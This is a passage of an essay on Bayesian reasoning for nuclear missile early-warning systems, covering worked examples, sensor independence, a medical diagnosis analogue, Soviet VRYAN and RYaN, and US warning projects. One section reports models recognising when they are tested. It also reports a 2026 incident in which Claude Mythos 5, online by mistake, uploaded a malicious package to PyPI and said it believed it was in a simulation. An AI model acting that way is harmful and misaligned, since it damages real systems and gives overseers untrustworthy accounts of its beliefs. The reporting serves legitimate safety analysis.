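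It is less clear whether suspicion changes what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Another study it cites found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so the first study's reassuring result may not apply to every model. At least one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model appeared to recognize the test.

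Researchers can sometimes prevent a model's recognition of a test from changing its behavior. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) so that it behaved as it did with real users. Applying this to missile alerts would require access to the model's internals. A simpler check would be to ask the model separately how likely the situation is to be real and how likely an attack is if the sensors are live. An officer needs the second answer, which a single probability could mix with the first.

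### A model that said it was in a simulation

In 2026 several Claude models acted on real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be isolated. They had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had put them online, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed.

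Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic's first review found such incidents in only six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. A model that assumed its surroundings were simulated would probably have been right in almost every run. If the stated belief was sincere, Mythos 5 had a sensible prior but failed to revise it when the evidence changed, as a warning agent might during a real attack.

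The belief may not have been sincere, however. Anthropic says the model's actions were consistent with knowing that the internet was real. When researchers edited the transcript to make this clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Convincing a warning agent that its sensors are live might therefore not be enough to make it act carefully.

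## Building skepticism in with explicit models and independent sensors

Engineers can build a warning program from trained detectors and explicit assumptions, so it doesn't have to learn all of Petrov's judgment from data or recall it from text as a language model would. The detectors can be trained on things sensors often record, such as rocket plumes, sunlit clouds and hardware faults. People can write down the base rate of attacks and the attack model, which no data can supply. A short program then uses Bayes' rule to combine these assumptions with the detectors' output. Doubt about an attack by five missiles would be a number in a table that anyone with access could read and dispute.

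### One alert, step by step

Suppose the designers list three causes of an alert: an attack, sunlight on clouds, and a hardware fault. They keep the calm figures from the earlier worked example, with an attack on 1 night in 100,000 and a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. They attribute 60% of false alarms to sunlight and 40% to faults. In 10 million nights, they would expect 95 alerts from attacks, 6,000 from sunlight and 4,000 from faults.

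An alert shows five missiles. In the attack model, 1% of attacks look this small, compared with half of false alarms, so the program multiplies the 95 by 0.01 and the other two numbers by 0.5.

A classifier then examines the image. Engineers trained it on equal numbers of plumes, reflections and images corrupted by faults, so the program can use its probabilities as relative likelihoods. It gives 80% for a plume, 19% for a reflection and 1% for a fault. Finally, a radar that would have detected 95% of attacks by this time shows nothing.

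| Evidence so far | Attack | Sunlight | Fault | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0.9% |
| Five missiles | 0.95 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0.02% |
| Image resembles a plume | 0.76 | 570 | 20 | 0.13% |
| Radar silent | 0.038 | 570 | 20 | 0.006% |

The classifier was 80% confident that it had found a plume, but the program calculates the chance of an attack as about 1 in 15,500, or 0.0065%. A commander who thinks that 20% of attacks are small can change that one entry without retraining anything, which raises the calculated chance of an attack to 0.13%.

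### Five detections or one

Petrov's siren sounded five times. Suppose the satellite is 100 times as likely to report a missile when one is there as when one is not. A program that treats the five reports as independent multiplies their likelihood ratios and gets ten billion. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the odds become 100,000 to 1 in favor of an attack. But if one fault caused all five reports, the last four add no evidence. The combined ratio stays at about 100, and the probability of an attack is about 0.1%.

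If the detections are partly dependent, the figure falls in between. Each later detection should multiply the odds by the chance of a further detection in an attack, divided by the chance of a further detection after a false one. If those chances are 99% and 80%, each later detection multiplies the odds by only 1.24, and all five together multiply them by about 235.

Even a rare shared fault limits the combined likelihood ratio. Suppose false detections are usually unrelated, but on 1 night in 10,000 a fault produces five at once. The combined ratio then cannot exceed 10,000, however improbable five separate errors would be. To justify a ratio of ten billion, engineers would have to show that such faults occur on fewer than 1 night in ten billion.

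American procedure partly protects against counting the same evidence twice. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, describes a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command that the Nautilus Institute obtained under freedom of information law. Warning messages travel by several routes at once, and software deletes the extra copies. A unit that reports one missile under two track numbers must cancel one of them immediately. These measures remove duplicate reports, but they would not reveal that five separate reports came from the same sunlit cloud.

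### What a second kind of sensor adds

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine, while radars detect radio waves that bounce off the missile, so a cloud that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. The US military therefore follows a practice called dual phenomenology, which requires two different information sources, mainly satellites and radar, to confirm an incoming missile before a retaliatory launch, as Jamestown explains.

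Suppose two kinds of sensor each detect 95% of attacks and give a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both give a false alarm on 1 night in a million, and an alert from both raises the probability of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to 90%. If a shared computer can also make both appear to report an attack on 1 night in 100,000, an alert from both raises the probability to only 45%. The false alarms caused by the training tape in 1979 and the faulty chip in 1980 both arose in computers downstream of the sensors.

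Two sensors can be independent with respect to one cause of error but not another. In 1983, a second infrared satellite at a different angle would probably have exposed the reflection, but a fault in software that both satellites used could have caused false alarms in both.

The value of radar silence as evidence depends on when and where the radar is scanning. In the worked example, silence divided the odds of an attack by 20. But silence should not change the odds before a missile would have risen above the radar's horizon.

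A radar system's silence is also weaker evidence against an attack when the system covers less of the area from which a threat could come. Strategic Command's instruction rates a system "green" if it covers at least 75% of that area. If attacks were equally likely from every part of the area, a system that only just qualified would miss about 29% of them, and its silence would divide the odds of an attack by only about 3.5. At 25% coverage, the bottom of the "yellow" band, silence would divide the odds by 1.3.

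A rule that both sensors must agree is easier to follow than a calculation, but it doesn't account for the missile count or the base rate. It also lowers the share of attacks detected from 95% to about 90%, and an enemy could try to exploit it by disabling the radars first. US forces relax the standard where time is shortest. Hayes notes that the instruction allows more false reports in exchange for speed when missiles are aimed at troops abroad.

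### A test of the split design in medicine

No published study appears to have tested this design on missile warning, but *MoBayes* tested a similar one in medical diagnosis. A language model talks to a simulated patient and converts the answers into findings. A separate program then calculates the diagnosis from a table of diseases, their frequencies and the probability of each symptom. The language model never receives the probabilities.

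The program also discounts doubtful answers. If *c* is the confidence in a finding, from 0 to 1, the program replaces the usual likelihood with

*c* × P(finding | disease) + (1 − *c*)

A warning program could treat a doubtful sensor the same way, and the effect would be large. Suppose a radar has a 95% chance of reporting a detection during an attack and a 1% chance otherwise. With full confidence in the radar, a detection multiplies the odds of an attack by 95, but with *c* at 0.9 it multiplies them by only about 9.

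The combined system used GPT-5.4-nano, a small, cheap model, and the researchers compared it with the full GPT-5.4 working alone on 50 patients and 49 possible diseases:

| Disease group | Patients | Combined system correct | GPT-5.4 alone correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 20 | 18 (90%) | 11 (55%) |
| Medium | 17 | 12 (71%) | 12 (71%) |
| Rare | 13 | 9 (69%) | 7 (54%) |

The combined system did better than GPT-5.4 on rare diseases by only two patients, and its accuracy fell more steeply from common to rare diseases. *MoBayes* calls the system's performance nearly flat based on a score that combines accuracy with willingness to answer, but even that score fell from 95 to 83.

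In another experiment, which gives better evidence, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write the table itself for 18 diseases, so the combined system of small model and table had no outside medical data. GPT-5.4 alone scored 95 on common diseases and 75 on rare ones, while the combined system scored 83 and 84. Overall accuracy was 72% for GPT-5.4, 70% for the combined system and 52% for the small model alone. GPT-5.4 apparently had the relevant knowledge about rare diseases but used it less consistently than a simple program did.

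That test favored the program, however, because the researchers created the patients by drawing each symptom independently, as the program's calculation assumes. Real symptoms often occur together, as false detections do. Accuracy also fell when the patients were generated from a different language model's table, from 70% to 52% in one test and from 64% to 42% in another, partly because the program's table lacked many of the patients' symptoms.

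Overall accuracy was 70% whether the program used the diseases' actual frequencies in the data as base rates or assumed all the diseases were equally common. Using the actual frequencies raised accuracy on moderately common diseases from 65% to 76% but lowered it on rare ones from 77% to 62%. The program asked at least 12 questions, and the answers were usually enough to outweigh the base rate. A warning program might have only three or four observations, so its base rate would matter much more, and a low one would make it more likely to dismiss a real attack.

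Two other features of the medical program would need changing for missile warning. The program chooses the question it expects to reduce uncertainty most, measured in bits. In the worked example, after the count of five, learning whether sunlight or a fault was to blame would remove about 0.97 bits, while learning for certain whether the alert was an attack would remove about 0.003. The program would therefore first investigate whether the cause was sunlight or a fault, because its measure doesn't account for how much worse an attack would be than either.

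The medical program can also diagnose only the diseases in its table. Suppose the three-cause warning program receives a coherent picture of 300 missiles, such as a training tape might produce, and that sunlight and hardware faults produce such a picture in only 1 false alarm in 10,000. The program would give a 99% probability of attack, and 82% even after the radar detected nothing. If the designers add "something else" as a fourth cause, responsible for 1 alert in 100 and producing such a picture half the time, those figures fall to 65% and 8%. Nobody can measure how often unforeseen causes produce alerts, but leaving them out amounts to assuming they never do.

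### When the written model is wrong

People who write down a prior or an attack model can get it badly wrong, as the KGB did with VRYAN, a program that compared Soviet and American strength. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), a declassified American review of the tensions of the early 1980s, reports that the program contained 40,000 weighted elements. About 200 employees kept its data up to date. The program set American power at 100, and its experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45, and the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, reportedly received a monthly report.

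The score measured relative strength, not the probability of an attack. KGB analysts connected the two by assuming that decisive superiority might tempt the United States to strike. The program's assessment of Soviet weakness may have been accurate. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their war aims required. But the analysts were guessing that weakness might lead to an attack, and the program did not test that assumption, despite its 40,000 elements.

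A related effort, Project RYaN, had agents abroad watch for signs of a coming strike, such as the amount of blood in blood banks. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer) describes a catalog of 292 such indicators. It quotes Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, who said agents had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. The reports then alarmed Moscow, which demanded more. A report that agents would file whether or not an attack was coming has a likelihood ratio close to 1, but Moscow treated it as evidence.

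Many indicators could also have the same cause. The NATO exercises of autumn 1983, which included Able Archer 83, involved a large airlift of troops, protective suits and a new format for nuclear release messages, all of which matched entries in the catalog. If a program gave each of 20 indicators a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and treated them as independent, together they would multiply the odds of an attack by about 3,300, even if one exercise had caused them all.

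In August 1984 a senior KGB officer raised with Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, "the problem of not getting deceived" by faulty indicators, but the reports continued until April 1989. It is uncertain how much any of this influenced Soviet leaders. The Advisory Board found no evidence that VRYAN was tied to military plans, and historians still disagree about how dangerous 1983 was.

American analysts made the opposite mistake. In 1984 they twice told the president they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board concluded that the evidence did not support such certainty. It warned that analysts tend to underestimate change because "the safest prediction is always that tomorrow will be like today". Assuming a very low base rate in a warning model carries the same risk of underestimating change.

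Writing the assumptions down does not prevent such errors, but it makes them easier to find. A reviewer could have asked why a score of 40 meant danger and whether weakness invited attack. A neural network trained on the KGB's reports might have reflected the same fear, with no single number for a reviewer to question.

### Who sets the prior, and when it moves

In Project RYaN, the same headquarters requested alarming signs, collected them and judged what they meant. A warning program would be safer if the people who set its base rate were independent of those who produce and assess the alerts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for nuclear systems to undergo regular independent reviews that take AI into account. These reviews could examine the program's prior, attack model and list of causes.

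The prior should rise in a crisis, but officials under pressure are poorly placed to decide by how much. They could agree on levels in advance, such as 1 in 100,000 in calm times, 1 in 10,000 when tension is high and 1 in 1,000 in a crisis, with written conditions for each. A raised level could expire after a week unless someone renewed it. That rule would have forced the KGB to keep justifying its alarm.

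The conditions used to set the prior must not include the alert itself. Suppose an alert leads officials to declare a crisis, and the program then evaluates the same alert using the crisis prior. The program's estimated probability of an attack would jump from 0.9% to 49% without any new evidence.

Other entries in the table may need to change at the same time. Exercises and extra flights could make false alarms more common, and small strikes could become more plausible. Procedures can also change. Under the 2011 instruction, staff who report missiles to forces abroad must normally take two separate actions to send a message, to prevent accidental release. In a crisis, a site commander may reduce this to one. If that led to more accidental reports, each report would deserve less trust while the prior was rising.

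### Reporting a range

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board recommended that analysts present each major interpretation of the evidence with a rough probability and the risk of wrongly rejecting it. A warning program could do something similar by showing how its answer depends on the assumptions people supplied. For the worked example, after the radar stays silent, the probability of an attack is:

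| | 1% of attacks are small | 20% of attacks are small |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.006% | 0.13% |
| Crisis | 0.6% | 11% |

The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest, and reporting a single number would hide this. All four are far below 99.9%, the threshold for acting when a false alarm would be 999 times worse than a miss, so someone who applied that threshold to a launch would decide against it whichever figure they accepted. Three are above the 0.1% threshold used earlier for starting bomber engines, so that decision depends on which assumptions the officers accept. The range covers only the assumptions in the table, and the true figure could lie outside it.

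### Current American projects

Software that Northrop Grumman developed for the US Space Force could supply one part of such a system. Sodders (2023) reports in *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The software assesses each track using features such as motion, speed and altitude. In a study of more than 100,000 tracks, it could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding any real ones. Reim reports in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the company planned to have it operating in 2025.

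Those figures imply about five real events a month. Removing 80% of false tracks raises the share that are real from about 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 240, so a track that passes the filter is still almost certainly false. If the study contained the usual mix of real and false tracks, only about 83 of its tracks were real. By the rule of three, the software could then have a true miss rate of up to about 3.6% for real missiles and still miss none in the study.

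A "real" event here is an actual missile, such as a test or a launch in a regional war, and none has been a nuclear attack on the United States. The ratio is therefore a base rate for missiles, and someone would still have to supply one for attacks. Unlike the detectors in the worked example, the software removes tracks from the operators' view. A detector that reported a likelihood ratio instead would let later evidence, such as a radar detection, make a doubtful track credible.

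The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) has a more ambitious project, the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, for which it accepted proposals until September 24, 2026. DIU wants software that combines video, satellite images, radar and classified intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores. People could review the alerts, or automated workflows could use them. The project covers space and missile threats in general, but Agahi discusses it as a possible source of technology for nuclear early warning.

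Some of DIU's requirements suit a design with explicit assumptions. DIU wants transparent reasoning, documentation that lets the government evaluate the models and their training data, and records of where data came from. Those records could help engineers find evidence that only appears independent, such as an intelligence report that repeats a satellite's detection.

The speed requirement is harder to reconcile with waiting for a second sensor. Results must appear within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably within two, but a radar may not be able to detect the missile for many minutes. The program could revise its estimate when radar data arrived, but an automated workflow might already have acted on the first estimate.

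The solicitation does not define confidence, and it mentions no base rate, maximum false-alarm rate or calibration test. A vendor could therefore offer a score that, like Oko's reliability rating, does not account for how rare attacks are. Strategic Command's instruction refers to ten measures of performance for warnings to forces abroad, but censors removed them from the public version. Governments have a reason for some of this secrecy, since an enemy who knew the attack model could design a strike to look like a false alarm. Reviewers with security clearances could still ask what probability of attack a program uses before any alert arrives, who chose it, and when they last changed it.
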